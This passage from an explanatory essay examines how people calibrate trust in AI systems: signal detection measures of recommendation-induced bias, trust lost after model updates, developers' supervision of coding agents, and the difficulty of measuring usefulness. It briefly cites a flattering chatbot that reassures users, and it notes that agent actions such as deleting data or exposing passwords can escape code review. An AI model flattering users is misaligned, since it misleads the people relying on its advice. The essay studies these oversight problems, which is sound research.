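Recommendations did change the kind of mistakes people made. Suppose a theme is present in 50 of 100 puzzles. One person says "present" for 30 of those 50 and for 10 of the other 50, while another says it for 40 and 20. Both are right 70 times, but the second accepts weaker evidence. Benk and Miller separate the two aspects with signal detection theory. If *H* is the share of real themes a person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

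- sensitivity, the ability to tell real themes from false ones, is *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), or about 1.1 for both people;
- the criterion, or how much evidence a person demands, is −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], or about 0.29 for the first person and −0.29 for the second.

Recommendations lowered participants' criterion for answering "present", whereas people who explored evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people with no AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because accuracy figures don't reveal it. A lower criterion would lead a detective to accuse more innocent people, but it might help a radiologist find more cancers. Participants also leaned strongly towards answering "not present" (the estimated baseline was 1.16), so the recommendations may have moved them closer to neutral. Even with this measure of process, researchers can't call a decision bad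 until someone says how harmful each kind of error is. And because the puzzles had known answers, the experiment doesn't show how Miller's approach would work in a large world.

Miller acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes effort. He intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to explore, so it is not meant for a radiologist with forty scans to read. Only three of more than 100 people at one of his talks preferred Bluster, but preferring Prudence in a lecture takes less effort than using it at work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

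### Software that changes after people have learned its faults

Even in a small world, people can suddenly lose calibrated trust if the software changes. Suppose a hospital reads equal numbers of scans showing calcium deposits and scans showing distorted tissue, and its software is right on 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. A radiologist who is right on 80% of each has learned to follow the software on deposits and use her own judgement on distortions, so she gets 87.5% right overall.

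An update then reverses the pattern, and the software is now right on 75% of deposits and 95% of distortions. Its average accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but if the radiologist keeps her old habits, her accuracy falls from 87.5% to 77.5%. Reversing her habits would restore her accuracy, but first she has to discover that the pattern has changed.

As Raees and Papangelis found, few experiments follow people for long enough to show how they adapt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the agent's longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so perhaps users extend their trust gradually instead of reassessing it with each release. But they also gave the agent more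 ambitious tasks over this period, and the product improved, so the trend doesn't isolate their response to a new model. It also doesn't show whether they noticed new kinds of error.

A hospital can reduce the problem by running the old and new versions of a model on the same past scans and telling its radiologists where the new one does worse. Someone who uses a chatbot for many different things has no such test set, and may not know that the model has changed.

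### Agents that carry out long tasks

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands, and it may take many before the user sees a result. In the sessions analysed in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

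Measures such as RAIR and RSR compare a person's first answer with the system's answer and the right one. Someone who asks an agent to build a website has no first answer for most of the agent's small choices, and many of those choices have several acceptable answers. She may also judge the result without judging the actions that produced it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data, or a file can expose passwords, without leaving any trace in the code.

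People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval about 20% of the time, while those with about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and intervening when necessary.

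That would be sensible, but the figures don't show that experienced users' trust is better calibrated. At the time, the product asked users to approve each action by default, so some may have changed the setting only because it annoyed them. Users who disliked the agent may have left before their 750th session. An interruption also doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To measure discrimination, researchers would also need to know how often users let a harmful action pass.

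Wu and colleagues found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. If trust followed what agents do well and badly, we might expect the kind of work to matter more, though developers' projects also differ. When asked what would make them give agents more freedom, developers wanted other things besides reliability. In more than half of their responses, they asked for agents with limits, agents whose work they could observe, or agents whose actions they could undo. Being able to undo an agent's actions makes misplaced trust less harmful, but it doesn't make trust more accurate.

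### Whether usefulness avoids the problem

Measuring usefulness avoids some of these difficulties. A company could give half its programmers an agent for six months and compare their work with that of the other half, without defining the right level of trust or dividing the agent's work into recommendations. This approach also doesn't require a fixed set of options. Researchers could lend the hiking tool to half the walkers on a mountain and count injuries in both groups, including among walkers who turned back.

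But they would have to agree on which outcomes to count. Suppose walkers with the tool finished 20 minutes sooner on average but got hurt twice as often. Whether the tool was useful would depend on how much a faster walk is worth compared with avoiding injuries, which a larger experiment couldn't determine.

Software development has the same problem even though programs are easy to test. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents. Where an agent wrote nearly all the code developers saved to their projects, they kept 65% of its lines, compared with 56% where people and agents both contributed. The higher rate may mean the agent's code was more useful, or, as Baumann and colleagues point out, that these developers just checked it less. The code they saved also introduced about three times as many security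 vulnerabilities per line.

Anthropic's success rates depend just as much on the definition of success. For users with at least intermediate expertise in the task, 91–92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28–33% met a stricter definition that required firm evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic based both figures on records of the sessions and didn't observe what happened to the work afterwards.

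A changing standard makes usefulness hard to judge too. People reassured by Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot would probably say its advice was useful. Researchers could ask people what they want before showing them any advice, then judge the result against their answers. But good advice sometimes changes what a person wants, and researchers using this method would count that advice as a failure.
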